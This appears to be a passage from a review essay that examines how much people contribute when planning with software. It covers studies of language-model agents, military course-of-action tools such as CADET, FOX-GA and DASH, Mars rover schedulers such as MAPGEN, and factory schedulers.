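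*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports the errors from what appear to be the same sessions. The result was wrong in one of nine attempts at the pizza order, five of ten at the recipes and ten of twelve at the aquarium prices. Being able to edit the plan did not prevent most of these mistakes. In the recipe task, the agent usually failed to scroll far enough down the page, and users could not have predicted this from a step that said to collect the recipes.

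Some users also changed what they counted as a correct result as they worked. One noticed that the agent had found five of six recipes and decided this was "probably good enough". Relaxing a goal in this way is a human contribution that a count of plan edits would not include.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues later designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Twelve people found errors faster with it, but their final judgments were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

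### Asking questions before drafting

An agent can also ask for the operator's requirements before it writes a plan. Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026) tested a "Plan Mode" for spreadsheets in *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, similar to those in coding tools such as Claude Code and Cursor. For a household budget, the agent might ask about the period it covers and the sources of income. People can answer in their own words or skip a question. The agent then writes a plan of up to seven short steps, including any assumptions it made about skipped questions.

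Twenty-four people used an agent to produce spreadsheets, with and without Plan Mode. With Plan Mode, they gave more of their requirements in answers to questions and made fewer refinements afterwards. They preferred Plan Mode, but the final spreadsheets were not notably different. Counting only corrections would therefore understate what people contributed with Plan Mode.

An agent that asks questions still has considerable influence, because it chooses the topics. A person who would have wanted a different kind of budget might never mention it while answering questions about dates and income. *Human Tool* (2026) takes this arrangement further by having an agent build a travel itinerary and call on the person at important decisions, much as it would call on another piece of software. In the HACT taxonomy, the machine then has most of the moderator role, even if the person makes every important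 choice.

### Whether these studies could detect origination

The laboratory studies could detect some of the steps that participants came up with themselves, but they were poorly designed to detect alternatives that participants came up with. None asked participants to write a plan before seeing the model's draft, so there is no record of what they would have proposed on their own.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested ways of making people think more critically about model-made plans. The interface always generated a plan before participants could see the model's draft text. Of the twelve people the researchers interviewed, only five had read the task material before using the AI. The other seven read it after the model's plan and draft had appeared, so they had little chance to form an independent view. They were in a similar position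 to the airline pilots who saw a suggested route at the start.

*Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026) describes an experiment in which 131 people chose goals for a parent's afternoon and a planner worked out how to achieve them. The system could also turn a person's own words into new goals, but the researchers switched this feature off so that everyone would solve the same problem, which made the results comparable. As a result, participants could not add goals of their own, which is one of the most important things a person can contribute.

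AMBIPOM's scoring had a similar drawback. Plans earned points for containing steps that the researchers considered essential. For finding the distance between two basketball players' birthplaces, one such step was to obtain coordinates and calculate the distance. If this criterion was applied strictly, a participant who used the simpler approach of having the agent look up the distance between the two cities would have lost a point.

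Researchers can use conversation records to study who originated an idea without setting up a laboratory task. Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026) developed CoTrace in *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*. It uses a language model to break a conversation's goals into small requirements and trace who introduced each one. They applied it to 638 real conversations with chatbots, including 76 about planning. People did most of the work of shaping goals, but the models contributed more to the details.

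In the planning conversations, the model introduced 37.74% of the requirements. In separate records of people planning with more autonomous agents, the model introduced 18.35%. The two sets differed in their models and in how people used them, so the comparison does not establish that agents leave more of the planning to people. The figures do show that researchers can measure who introduced the requirements if they record where each one came from.

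CoTrace also tries to capture indirect influence. Suppose the model drafts a crowded day in Manhattan and the user responds by asking for a rest after lunch. The user introduced the requirement, but the draft prompted it. CoTrace adds up such influences with this formula:

M(p, ρ, r) = the sum of I(a → r) over all of p's actions a in role ρ

Here, p is the person or the model, r is a requirement, and I(a → r) is the influence of action a on that requirement. The role ρ can be shaping goals, carrying out work, or something else. In a sample of 30 requirements that came from users, the model most often influenced the requirement through a draft or other piece of work (60%). Producing a draft probably counts as carrying out work, so the model's share of goal-shaping may leave out much of the influence its drafts have on people.

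Asking people what they contributed is unreliable. When ten users saw CoTrace's analysis of their conversations, their estimates of who had contributed what changed by nearly two points on a five-point scale. CoTrace can also make mistakes, although more than 90% of its labels were accurate in a sample the researchers checked by hand. It also can't identify ideas that people had but never typed.

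Having some people sketch a plan first would reveal more of those ideas. Researchers could then count how many different approaches appeared in the sketches and how many remained in the final plans. Cocoa would suit this test because its users bring questions from their own research and often have relevant knowledge that the model lacks.

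## Comparisons and exercises with military course-of-action tools

Military staffs write several plans of their own before anyone chooses one, a step that the language-model studies left out. Researchers can therefore compare a machine's plans with plans that people made without it. But most comparisons so far come from the people who built or paid for the tools.

### How a staff develops courses of action

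The US Army's standard planning method starts from a higher headquarters' orders and the commander's idea of what the operation should achieve. According to Kott, Budd and colleagues (2016) in *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations*, the commander then typically develops at least three courses of action, which should differ in something important, such as which unit makes the main attack. Each consists of a sketch on a map and a short written statement.

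Three or four staff officers then spend two to eight hours working out the details and wargaming the options. For each action, they consider how the enemy might react and how their own side could respond. They record the results in a synchronization matrix, a large table with a column for each time period and a row for each function, such as logistics or intelligence. The commander compares the results and chooses an option. In joint headquarters, according to War on the Rocks, a temporary team from across the staff may develop the options itself and recommend one.

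According to Hayes and Schlabach in *FOX-GA*, wargaming one friendly option against one enemy option by hand takes 10 to 15 minutes, so testing three against three would take at least an hour and a half. They report that staffs often have time for only a few options, and sometimes for just one. *AI-enabled wargaming in the military decision making process* adds that many assumptions go untested. Software can help by working out the details of an officer's idea or by supplying the ideas.

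### CADET: filling in an officer's plan

CADET, which Kott and colleagues developed for the US Army, works out the details of a course of action. An officer enters the sketch and statement that describe it, which usually contain 2 to 20 high-level tasks. CADET starts with the most important and most constrained tasks and breaks them into 10 to 20 smaller activities. It assigns units, routes and times to these activities, estimates losses and supplies, and then expands the next batch of tasks.

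CADET also plans for the enemy's reactions. If one unit has to pass through another's lines, for example, CADET adds an enemy artillery attack on the passing unit, then adds tasks to locate the guns and fire back. It stops there because the developers found that further rounds were too speculative to be useful.

The finished plan can contain 500 actions and takes about 20 seconds to produce on a laptop. If the plan breaks a constraint, CADET completes it anyway and highlights the problem, since officers often know a way around it or decide to accept the risk. They can then edit the matrix, or change the sketch and run CADET again. Officers could also expand a plan in small stages and make changes along the way, but they typically did this only a few times before they trusted CADET and had it write the whole plan at once.

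To compare CADET with human staffs, Kott and colleagues took five brigade attacks from past Army exercises, along with the original staffs' sketches and handwritten matrices. CADET worked from the same sketches. A retired officer then edited its matrices, changing or deleting no more than 2–3% of the entries. The researchers made two versions of every matrix, one in a typically human style and one in a tidy machine style. Nine judges, mostly serving colonels and lieutenant colonels, graded four matrices each from 1 to 10 without knowing how each was produced.

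CADET's plans averaged 4.2 and the human staffs' plans 4.4, on a scale where 5 meant the typical quality of current practice. The difference was not statistically significant, but this does not show that the plans were equally good, because there were only 36 gradings and they varied widely. By a rough calculation, the result is compatible with CADET being anywhere from 1.5 points worse to 1.1 points better. How a plan was presented may have mattered more than whether CADET or a human staff produced it. The human plans averaged 3.9 in their original style and apparently about 5.0 after the researchers tidied them up, though that gap could also be due to chance.

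Kott and colleagues report that a plan took about 0.4 person-hours with CADET and 16 without it. They estimated the 16 hours from similar exercises because they had no records of how long the original staffs had worked. They also left out the time needed to enter the sketch into CADET. The saving is probably real, but the factor of 40 is only an estimate.

The human staffs supplied every basic concept. In a few cases the original written statement was missing, and the researchers reconstructed it partly from the staff's finished matrix, so CADET received some information from the plan it was being compared with. The test compares two ways of adding detail to an officer's concept. It does not show that CADET could have produced the concept, and CADET's developers say it relies on the user for that.

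### Officers using CADET themselves

Rasch, Kott and Forbus (2002), in *AI on the Battlefield*, tested CADET as part of the ICCES toolset. Eight Army officers with 11 to 23 years of service formed two groups of four. One group planned by hand while the other used ICCES, and they swapped the next day. Each group had to deliver three sketches with statements, plus a detailed matrix for the option it preferred.

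The officers came up with all the options and edited about 10–15% of the entries in the machine's matrices. Rasch and colleagues infer that the officers agreed with the overwhelming majority of the plan. But the officers had trouble understanding the matrices, which were unusually large and detailed, so they may have left some entries alone because they couldn't follow them.

Rasch and colleagues saw no sign that the tools made plans less imaginative, and suggested that faster planning could let staffs explore more unconventional options. The experiment could not test this because both groups had to produce exactly three options. The researchers, who included one of CADET's developers, acknowledged that they ran too few trials for statistically valid results. They thought the tools could save several hours, mainly in the detailed planning, though drawing the sketch on a computer might be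 no faster than by hand.

### FOX-GA: breeding the options

FOX-GA also supplies the options. It represents a course of action as a string of 36 bits, which record details such as where each unit goes and when to use the reserve. About 45 billion valid plans are possible. FOX-GA starts with random plans and tests each one in simplified simulated battles against six typical enemy plans. It then combines plans in pairs, randomly changes a few bits, keeps the better results and repeats this for many generations.

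A genetic algorithm's population tends to fill up with near-copies of its best plan. To prevent this, FOX-GA compares two parent plans with their two offspring. It keeps the best of the four and the next best that arranges the units differently across the routes.

Hayes and Schlabach report that FOX-GA could evaluate 3,000 plans a minute. The officer sees the best 10 to 20 and picks three to five for detailed planning, or changes a setting such as the acceptable risk and runs the program again. The officer therefore sets priorities and chooses, but does not create any of the plans. In the version they describe, even the six enemy plans were built in.

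FOX-GA selects which plans to show the officer by their average score over the six battles. Suppose one plan scores 9 against five of the enemy plans and 0 against the sixth, while another scores 7 against all six. The first averages 7.5 and ranks higher, although many commanders would prefer the second, which the officer cannot choose if FOX-GA filters it out.

FOX-GA's plans covered 23 different arrangements of units, compared with 45 for a simpler search method using the same simulator, but were better within each arrangement. Hayes and Schlabach call early demonstrations to military users promising, but they had no results yet on whether officers considered a wider range of plans. They had scheduled a detailed user evaluation for summer 1998.

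### Weasel: listing what the enemy might do

*Weasel*, by Hayes, Larson and Ravinder, describes a companion tool that generates enemy courses of action. The analyst specifies the enemy's mission and forces, and switches assumptions on or off, such as whether the enemy will cover every route. Weasel then lists every arrangement of enemy units that fits these inputs. The analyst can drag units to new positions, change the assumptions and run Weasel again, then select the few options that matter most.

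Eighteen US service members tried it on three scenarios. Five were experts with at least six years' experience, and the other thirteen had an intermediate level of experience. Each participant used three procedures:

- See Weasel's options first, then write a set that could include them.
- Write a set first, then see Weasel's and revise.
- Write a set first, then choose between that whole set and Weasel's.

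Two evaluators with Army experience graded the sets from 1 to 10. Hayes and colleagues do not say whether the evaluators knew which sets came from people who had used Weasel. The intermediates' sets improved significantly with Weasel (p = 0.0002), to roughly the experts' level. The experts' sets did not change significantly, but five people are too few to rule out a benefit.

In one scenario, Weasel's list left out every option in which the enemy defended all the routes. Average quality did not fall, but some participants repeated the omission. The paper gives their number as three in one place and five in another, and reports that three of the five were experts. Only one person made the same mistake without Weasel.

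Four of those five had written their own options before seeing Weasel's. Hayes and colleagues therefore found no sign that drafting first protects people from planning software's mistakes, although they understood that it had protected airline pilots. But two of the three procedures began with a draft, so about twice as many participants would have drafted first as not. One of those two procedures also let participants adopt Weasel's list only as a whole, so anyone who adopted it also accepted its omission. The result is a reason not to rely on drafting alone, but it is too weak to show that drafting makes no difference.

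### COA-GPT: asking a language model

Goecks and Waytowich (2024), of the US Army Research Laboratory, developed COA-GPT, which uses a language model instead of a purpose-built planner. The user gives GPT-4 Turbo a description of the mission, terrain and forces, and the system adds extracts from military doctrine. Within seconds, the model returns a plan with a command for every unit. The user can then ask for changes in ordinary language.

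COA-GPT was tested in a modified version of the strategy game StarCraft II, in which a force had to cross a river and capture an objective. The score gave 10 points for each unit that crossed a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed, and subtracted 10 for each unit lost or driven back across. COA-GPT's best version had an average score 3.4% lower than one human expert's and lost more of its own units. The comparison was uneven because the expert controlled the units throughout the battle, while COA-GPT gave each unit a single command at the start.

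For the human feedback in the test, Goecks and Waytowich used the same two instructions for every plan. The first was to send both aviation units against the enemy's aircraft. The second was to have a scout guard one bridge and split most of the remaining force into two groups to attack the enemy's artillery. The second instruction outlined a new approach, so a person originated much of the final concept. Scores generally rose with feedback, but fixed instructions cannot show what a commander would have wanted to change. The researchers also prompted the system for only one course of action, so the test did not involve choosing among options, which the system is supposed to support.

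### The Air Force's DASH experiments

In 2025, the US Air Force ran several two-week experiments called DASH, in which six companies and a military team built planning tools and tested them with serving personnel. DASH 2, held that summer, was about matching weapons to targets. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that machines generated 30 times more options than human-only teams. Major General Robert Claude, who helped lead the project, gave a much smaller ratio in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*: ten machine options to three human ones.

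DASH 3, in September, required fuller courses of action. The best-known figures come from the Air Force's own account, Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*.

| | DASH 2 | DASH 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Machine time | About 8 seconds | Under a minute |
| Human time | About 16 minutes | About 19 minutes |
| Number of options | "30 times more", or 10 against 3 | No comparison published |
| Quality, according to the Air Force | Accuracy "on par" with people | 97% viable for the best tool, 48% for people |

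In DASH 2, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems, or about 300 per problem. Claude said that not all the machine's options were viable. For example, a tool might choose an infrared weapon without accounting for cloud. According to the official account, 70% of one algorithm's recommendations were valid before a possible correction. At that rate, somebody would have to find about 90 invalid options among every 300.

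According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026), the human-only teams in DASH 3 had one hour to solve problems that the organisers had deliberately chosen from outside the teams' normal training, such as protecting a drifting Navy vessel. They also had to absorb about 20 pages of new material and work with unfamiliar, unclassified data. The machines received the same material, but the company behind the 97% result had first cleaned up the data and translated the written parts for its software.

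The Air Force, which sponsored the experiment, also judged which options were viable. *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) describes viability as essentially whether a plan could work within constraints such as fuel and the available forces. Viable plans can still be poor or almost identical to one another. The published comparison also favours the machines because it sets the best of several tools against the typical human result.

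The DASH 3 simulation did not fully include weather, so people added its effects by hand. Because some of the bad options in DASH 2 came from ignoring weather, a more realistic test might produce a figure lower than 97%.

One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some of the machine's plans as "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. This implies that officers modified them, but the Air Force's account does not count the changes or any new approaches that people added. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the project, said that none of the tools was ready for operational use. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes a later experiment in which a joint crew could use several companies' tools through one interface. This official account gives no figures for viability or the number of options.

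### Exercises and tools in 2026

A brigade of the 101st Airborne Division used language models in a major exercise in April 2026, but not to develop courses of action. Its commander, Colonel Ryan Bell, said in Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* (2026) that such models don't really understand three-dimensional space. The staff used them to analyse the mission and draft orders, and could issue a first warning order in under half an hour. This left more time for wargaming, and the battalions finished preparing their defences 72 hours early.

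These are the commander's figures, and no similar brigade did the exercise without AI for comparison. Bell's view of the models is also a judgment about the tools the brigade had, not a test result. But the brigade showed that a staff can use AI extensively and still come up with all its own options.

Small Wars Journal (2026) describes an experiment in which language models helped officers at the Army's Command and General Staff College wargame courses of action. In an account of such games in Small Wars Journal, each turn took 15 to 25 minutes. Officers met for 60 to 90 seconds to check the results and corrected loss estimates that looked too optimistic. The U.S. Army's *US Army Command and General Staff College leads AI integration* claims that the AI in a November 2025 exercise found blind spots in students' plans. If so, it may have prompted people to come up with something better, but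 the claim is weak evidence because it comes from the institution that ran the exercise.

Some tools now in service generate options. Richards and Arrington report that the Pentagon's Agent Network, launched in June 2026, turns intelligence and operational data into options for commanders within seconds, while people still select the targets. NATO's Maven Smart System became fully operational in August, and about 550 people had used it in exercises, according to Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026). Scale AI, which sells planning software, advertises a 36% reduction in planning time in *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*. The advertisement cites a project at two US commands but does not explain how the reduction was measured. These figures for speed and use do not measure how often commanders change the options or add their own.

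### Does the software widen the choice?

The main argument for these tools is that a staff with more options is less likely to miss a good one, while the main concern is that officers will stop forming options themselves. Hochfellner (2026), in *Operational Art In The Digital Age*, warns against relying uncritically on AI as it gets better at operational planning. Richards and Arrington want AI to do much of the work of producing information but fear that a headquarters that cuts too many experts will cope badly when it loses a network link or a key officer.

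| Tool or exercise | Who supplied the basic concept | What people did with the machine's output |
|---|---|---|
| CADET and ICCES | Officers | Edited 2–3% of entries in the blind test and 10–15% in ICCES |
| FOX-GA | The program | Designed for officers to choose or change settings; no user results |
| Weasel | Both | Chose, copied or revised enemy options |
| COA-GPT | The program, then the researchers | Applied two fixed instructions |
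| DASH | The program, in the machine's plans | Built on some plans; amount of editing unknown |
| 101st Airborne exercise | Officers | Used AI for analysis and orders, not for options |

A program can generate many options that are all variations on the same approach. With ten aircraft, six weapons and five flight paths, it can list 300 ways to attack one target without including the option of jamming its radar instead. The DASH figures give the number of solutions but not the number of different approaches among them. FOX-GA's designers took this problem more seriously and made the program keep different arrangements of units, though they chose which differences counted.

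Weasel provides the best evidence that software can help people consider more options, because the less experienced participants produced better sets of options with it. It also provides the clearest evidence that software can narrow what people consider when its list is incomplete, since a few participants left out a whole class of enemy plans that Weasel had omitted.

None of the experiments can show whether officers lose the ability to form their own options. In the CADET and ICCES tests, people had to supply the concepts, and in the 101st Airborne's exercise the commander decided that they should. A loss of skill would probably take months or years to appear, and even the DASH experiments lasted only two weeks each.

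## Planning the daily work of Mars rovers

For years, NASA staff used a mixed-initiative planner called MAPGEN to plan each day's activities for Spirit and Opportunity, two rovers that landed on Mars in January 2004. None of the military experiments lasted nearly as long. In 2005, Ferguson and colleagues observed that few successful systems of this kind had reached practical use, which makes MAPGEN's record unusually valuable, though much of it comes from the people who built the system.

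### One planning day

Each planning cycle began with the data a rover had sent to Earth from its last working day. Staff then had 19.5 hours to study the data and prepare the next day's commands (Bresina, Jónsson and colleagues, *Mixed-Initiative Planning in MAPGEN*).

Scientists first requested more observations than the rover could make so that the final plan would use all the rover's resources. Staff combined these requests with engineering work and entered that day's constraints in a separate program. They might require three pictures of the atmosphere to be taken between 30 minutes and six hours apart.

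An operator then loaded the activities into MAPGEN. MAPGEN broke each observation into smaller activities, added supporting ones, and searched for start times that obeyed the constraints and the mission's safety rules. If fitting in an activity took more effort than its priority justified, MAPGEN left it out. The operator could move or remove activities, and MAPGEN adjusted others to keep the plan valid. The operator then presented the plan to scientists and engineers, who criticised it and, if all went well, approved it with minor changes.

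People therefore decided what the rover should study, while the planner supplied supporting activities and many of the start times.

### A few activities at a time

Operators could choose how much of the planning to automate.

| Command | What the operator supplied | What the planner did | Reported use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan all | Nothing further | Fitted in as much science as it could | Rare |
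| Plan selected goals | A group of activities | Fitted them into the existing plan | Often |
| Place selected goals | One activity and a rough time | Placed it as close to that time as possible | Not stated |

"Plan all" nearly achieved its goal of fitting as many observations as possible into the plan. But operators had to defend the plan at the approval meeting, and its lack of intuitive structure made it hard to explain. The automatic plans also did not reflect preferences that nobody had encoded, such as which observations the scientists would least mind losing.

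Adding activities in small groups produced similar plans, but let operators understand and adjust each stage. Operators also had a complete plan ready at almost any time, which mattered when a deadline was near.

Army officers using CADET, by contrast, soon gave up planning in stages. The rover operators may have kept planning that way because they had to justify their plan to a room full of people whose observations it might have dropped.

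### Keeping the rest of the plan in place

MAPGEN's developers, like those of TRIPS, wanted each change to leave most of the existing plan alone. MAPGEN therefore kept a reference schedule, a record of where the operator had last seen or put each activity. After a change, it displayed a valid schedule as close to that record as possible.

In *MAPGEN*, Ai-Chang, Bresina and colleagues give the example of a picture that the rover must take between 10:10 and 10:30. Suppose an arm measurement must also start at least 30 minutes after the picture starts, but no later than 10:50. The picture is initially scheduled for 10:10 and the measurement for 10:40. If the operator drags the picture to 10:15, the measurement has to start between 10:45 and 10:50, and the planner chooses 10:45 because it is closest to the original time. MAPGEN doesn't let the operator drag the picture past 10:20, because a later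 start would leave no valid time for the measurement.

Some activities, such as driving and moving the arm, cannot overlap, so the planner has to order them. If an operator dragged one towards the other, MAPGEN kept their order by pushing the other activity along. Operators sometimes wanted to swap the two, so the developers added a "super-move", which removed the dragged activity from the plan and searched for a valid place near where the operator dropped it. If the search failed, the plan stayed as it was.

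Automatic changes could still be hard to follow. In *Planning Applications for Three Mars Missions with Ensemble*, Aghevli, Bachmann and colleagues (2006) write that it can be "very disconcerting for activities to jump around" for no apparent reason, even when the planner is correcting a real violation. Small changes are easier to accept, but if moving one picture also shifts a heater activity two hours away, the operator still needs to know how the two are connected.

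### The same job five years later

*A Retrospective Snapshot of the Planning Processes in MER Operations* (Barrett, Bass and colleagues, 2009) describes how the work had changed by the mission's fifth year. Staff began with a "skeleton plan", an Excel spreadsheet that set out blocks of time for each type of work and estimated the energy they would use. Scientists chose observations to fit the blocks. As a result, most sessions with MAPGEN had become "a simple plan inspection process".

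When operators changed a plan, they mainly deleted or shortened observations to save resources and moved others earlier to fill the gaps. Staff had linked each day's observations in a fixed sequence to make these changes easy. But the links made it difficult to make large changes, such as moving an observation to another day, and people rarely asked for such changes. Barrett and colleagues attribute the rarity of these requests to the difficulty and the lack of time, so it doesn't show that scientists were content with the original arrangement.

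### Time saved and science added

Planning one Martian day's activities initially took up to four hours. By 2009, planning as many as three days often took less than 45 minutes. The apparent sixteenfold speedup per day compares the slowest early sessions with typical later ones and leaves out the skeleton plans, which often took up to 15 minutes each. Including them would halve the speedup. The work had also become simpler, because each planning shift could now schedule only one drive, even when it covered three days.

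Barrett and colleagues credit the skeleton plans for the shorter planning time, and say these became possible only after months of experience. MAPGEN was already in use when planning took four hours, so the time saved did not come from introducing automated planning.

The best-known figure for MAPGEN's scientific benefit comes from a NASA press release early in the mission, carried by SpaceNews, which says MAPGEN increased the amount of science by 20% to 40%. Mission staff made this estimate, and the MAPGEN project leader and his team passed it on. The release does not explain how they measured science or what they compared it with. Both rovers used MAPGEN, so neither could serve as a comparison. The release puts the development cost at $3.25 million over three years.

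The people who build a system have reasons to report success, but they also know details that an outsider could miss. Bresina and colleagues' admission that people rarely used "plan all" is fairly convincing because it reflects badly on the most ambitious part of their system. Their list of shortcomings is less clearly against their interest, since it also helped justify research they had already begun.

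The larger problem is that neither the builders nor Barrett and colleagues report how many activities operators moved, how often they overruled a suggested time, or how many plans the approval meeting changed. The mission had produced nearly 2,000 plans by 2006, according to Aghevli and colleagues, but the best available measures of how people used MAPGEN are the words "rarely" and "often".

### Explanations with hundreds of constraints

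The clearest lesson for Bresina and colleagues was that the planner needed to give better explanations, especially when it could not fit in an activity. MAPGEN could produce a "nogood", a minimal set of constraints that cannot all hold. Operators found this useful when editing the scientists' constraints. During planning, however, a nogood could contain hundreds of items, including ordering decisions the planner had made earlier and operators had never seen. Only the developers used these explanations, to find bugs.

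The team then shortened the explanations by combining related constraints into single statements, which typically made them about a tenth as long. An explanation with 300 constraints would still have about 30 statements, too many to study before a meeting, so the team proposed summarising it further and letting operators expand any part that was still unclear.

Operators also wanted to express preferences. They could require a measurement between 10:00 and 15:00, but could not say that noon would be best. Some wanted to protect part of a plan from automatic changes, or to break a rule temporarily while working out an idea. They also could not ask what they would have to give up for a longer drive. An answer would help people compare alternatives, while a list of conflicting constraints mainly helps them repair an existing plan.

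### A planner that waits for instructions

NASA researchers spent hundreds of hours observing rover operations before designing SPIFe, a new interface for the Phoenix lander and the Curiosity rover. McCurdy, Pyrzak and Vera (2006), in *The design of efficient ground software tools*, argue that MAPGEN's technology was sound but that its developers had paid too little attention to how people would interact with it.

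SPIFe let operators put activities almost anywhere, even if this broke a rule. The planner listed the violations and tried to explain them, but it did not change the plan until the operator selected "Fix Violations". It could then move activities or remove any it could not repair. The display marked every activity that had moved, and the operator could undo the changes.

This design also suited missions because staff sometimes waive a safety rule, for example when a spacecraft is already in danger and breaking the rule would reduce the risk. A planner that always enforces the rules in its model would reject a plan that staff had approved.

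The drawback is that operators can overlook or dismiss an important warning. The 2006 papers describe the design and the reasons for it but do not compare plans made with MAPGEN and SPIFe, so they can't show whether the extra control led to better plans. Its appeal to operators is easier to understand. Aghevli, Bencomo and McCurdy complain in *Scheduling and Planning Interface for Exploration (SPIFe)* (2011) that many planning interfaces do not let people try different solutions without fear of losing their work.

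### Explaining a failed activity on Perseverance

The Perseverance mission, whose rover landed in 2021, returned to a more automatic scheduler. *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (Agrawal, Yelamanchili and Chien, 2020) describes a program that places activities one by one, in order of priority, and never moves them afterward. An activity placed early may therefore take the only time that would have suited one placed later.

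A companion tool, Crosscheck, explains why an activity did not fit in the schedule. It first reruns the scheduler with shorter lists, halving the range each time, to find the point in the sequence where the activity became impossible. For the 64th activity, this takes about six runs. Crosscheck then looks for the smallest combination of constraints that leaves no room for the activity.

Suppose an hour-long arm measurement must take place between 10:00 and 13:00. The arm is free only from 12:00 to 15:00, and the measurement cannot overlap with a radio session from 12:00 to 13:00. Any two of these constraints leave a free hour, but all three together do not. Crosscheck would report the three as a group, which is much easier to use than a nogood with hundreds of constraints. The operator would then decide whether to let the measurement finish at 14:00, free the arm an hour earlier, or move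 the radio session.

Checking every combination can be slow because the number doubles with each added constraint, but seven constraints have only 127 combinations.

Agrawal and colleagues wrote before the landing, so they describe how the mission intended to use the tools. They also planned to move the scheduler onto the rover itself. Activities on Curiosity had finished on average 28% sooner than predicted, and an onboard scheduler could use the spare time without waiting for instructions from Earth. Operators would then approve activities, priorities and constraints, and the rover would choose the exact times.

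Automation has also reached drive planning, which was mainly manual for Spirit and Opportunity. NASA JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* reports that Perseverance drove 210 metres and 246 metres in December 2025 along waypoints from a generative AI model. A news aggregator's summary, Particle News' *NASA Confirms Perseverance's First AI-Planned Drives on Mars*, adds that engineers made minor edits to the route. It doesn't give the number of edits, and even a minor one could matter, for example by keeping a wheel out of soft sand.

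### Crews who schedule their own day

On a long mission far from Earth, astronauts may have to change their schedules without waiting for advice from the ground. NASA has tested this with volunteers in a simulated spacecraft called the Human Exploration Research Analog. In *Validation of Self-Scheduling Countermeasures in NASA's HERA Campaign 6* (Karasinski, Shelat and Marquez, 2025), sixteen crew members each scheduled a day for their whole crew, half of them with software aids. Those with the aids were 20% faster and broke 33% fewer constraints, but neither difference was statistically significant.

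*Crew Autonomy through Self-Scheduling* (Marquez, 2025) reports preliminary results from crews who received a finished schedule with some flexible activities. They didn't have to reschedule anything, but they moved about one in four of the flexible activities. This is one of the few edit rates from people who had to follow the schedule they were editing.

About half of the changes shifted the start time by 30 minutes or less, a third by 10 or less and a sixth by 5 or less. Marquez concludes that even small adjustments were worth the crew's time. She found three patterns, in which crews brought a future activity forward to the present, adjusted one slightly, or postponed one that was due to start. How often they made changes varied between missions and crew roles but had no significant link to age or personality.

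Many of these changes kept the schedule in line with what the crew was doing. Someone who finishes a repair early and starts the next task ten minutes ahead of time has changed the plan, but not necessarily because anything was wrong with it. Counting every such change as a disagreement would overstate how often crews objected to their schedules.

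## Field studies of factory schedulers and their software

The crews who moved one in four flexible activities were keeping their own day on track. In a factory, this is the job of a scheduler, which here means a person, not the software.

A scheduler decides which order runs on which machine, and when. Suppose two orders are waiting for the same machine. Order A takes five hours and is due in six, while order B takes two hours and is due in seven. Running A first finishes both on time. Running B first makes A an hour late but cuts the average time to finish an order from 6 hours to 4.5. Software that minimises average completion time would start with B, while software that minimises lateness would start with A.

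If orders A and B need the same machine and the schedule has less than an hour to spare, an hour's breakdown before either order starts will make one of them late. Software can calculate which delay costs less by its formula. A scheduler can also phone B's customer and ask whether tomorrow morning would do, or find somebody willing to stay late. If the material for A fails to arrive, the scheduler may know of another order that could use the machine in the meantime.

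### Where the theory stopped

Scheduling theory has mostly treated scheduling as putting a known set of orders into the best sequence. Wiers and McKay (2006), in *The human factor in planning and scheduling*, list ten assumptions behind this view, including that objectives and constraints stay the same for the whole period and that a Monday is like any other day. In process plants and highly automated work cells, these assumptions hold well enough for the factory to follow the computed plan. In the fastest-changing factories they describe, plans for the immediate future might change every half hour, and the objectives almost as quickly.

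In *Organizational, systems and human issues in production planning, scheduling and control*, MacCarthy (2006) adds that the theory treats a schedule as finished once it is computed. In practice, much of the work is making sure that materials, people and machines are ready at the scheduled time. *Production Scheduling Theory*, a 2000 paper based on consulting work in Australasia, argues that the sequence often hardly matters. Where orders take less time to make than the planning period, almost any sequence will do. Elsewhere, managers often negotiate for enough capacity to make scheduling fairly easy.

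### The studies

Kenneth McKay, Frank Safayeni and John Buzacott concluded from a preliminary field study that job-shop scheduling theory applied only to situations that were basically static, and published the finding in *Job-Shop Scheduling Theory* (1988). Other researchers then spent time in factories. MacCarthy and Wilson collected several case studies, including work by Webster, Harvey and Vernon, in *Human Performance in Planning and Scheduling* (2001). Later studies include Boasson's *Human Aspects of Scheduling* (2007) and *Scheduling the scheduling task* (2017) by Larco, Fransoo and Wiers.

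| Researchers | Site and length | Method |
|---|---|---|
| McKay, Safayeni and Buzacott | Two studies of six months each, one at a circuit-board factory | Analysis of the scheduler's tasks and decisions |
| McKay and Wiers | One plant over nine years | Visits every week or two while developing its scheduling software |
| Wiers | Four schedulers at a truck manufacturer | Quantitative model of actions, disturbances and performance |
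| Jackson, Wilson and MacCarthy | Seven schedulers in four companies | Observation, interviews and questions about past decisions |
| Webster | One scheduler at a maker of cutting tools | Field study of a largely manual process |
| Harvey | Twelve small and medium-sized firms making goods to order | Study of production supervisors |
| Vernon | A lingerie factory, before and during the introduction of planning software | Observation of the production manager |
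| Boasson | One scheduler at a chemical plant, including a seven-hour session | Thinking aloud, plus interviews |
| Larco and colleagues | Eight schedulers at a chemical company, 19 eight-hour shifts | Researchers logged every task |

Much of the detail about the first three studies comes from Wiers and McKay's review of their own fieldwork. Wiers and McKay, who argued that schedulers matter, therefore chose many of the examples themselves.

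### Work that leaves no trace in the schedule

Jackson, Wilson and MacCarthy found that the seven schedulers they studied spent little time generating schedules. An information system had usually done this already, and the schedulers worked on turning the result into actual production. Their tasks included checking data and making up for weaknesses elsewhere in the company, such as a late order that had caused a critical shortage.

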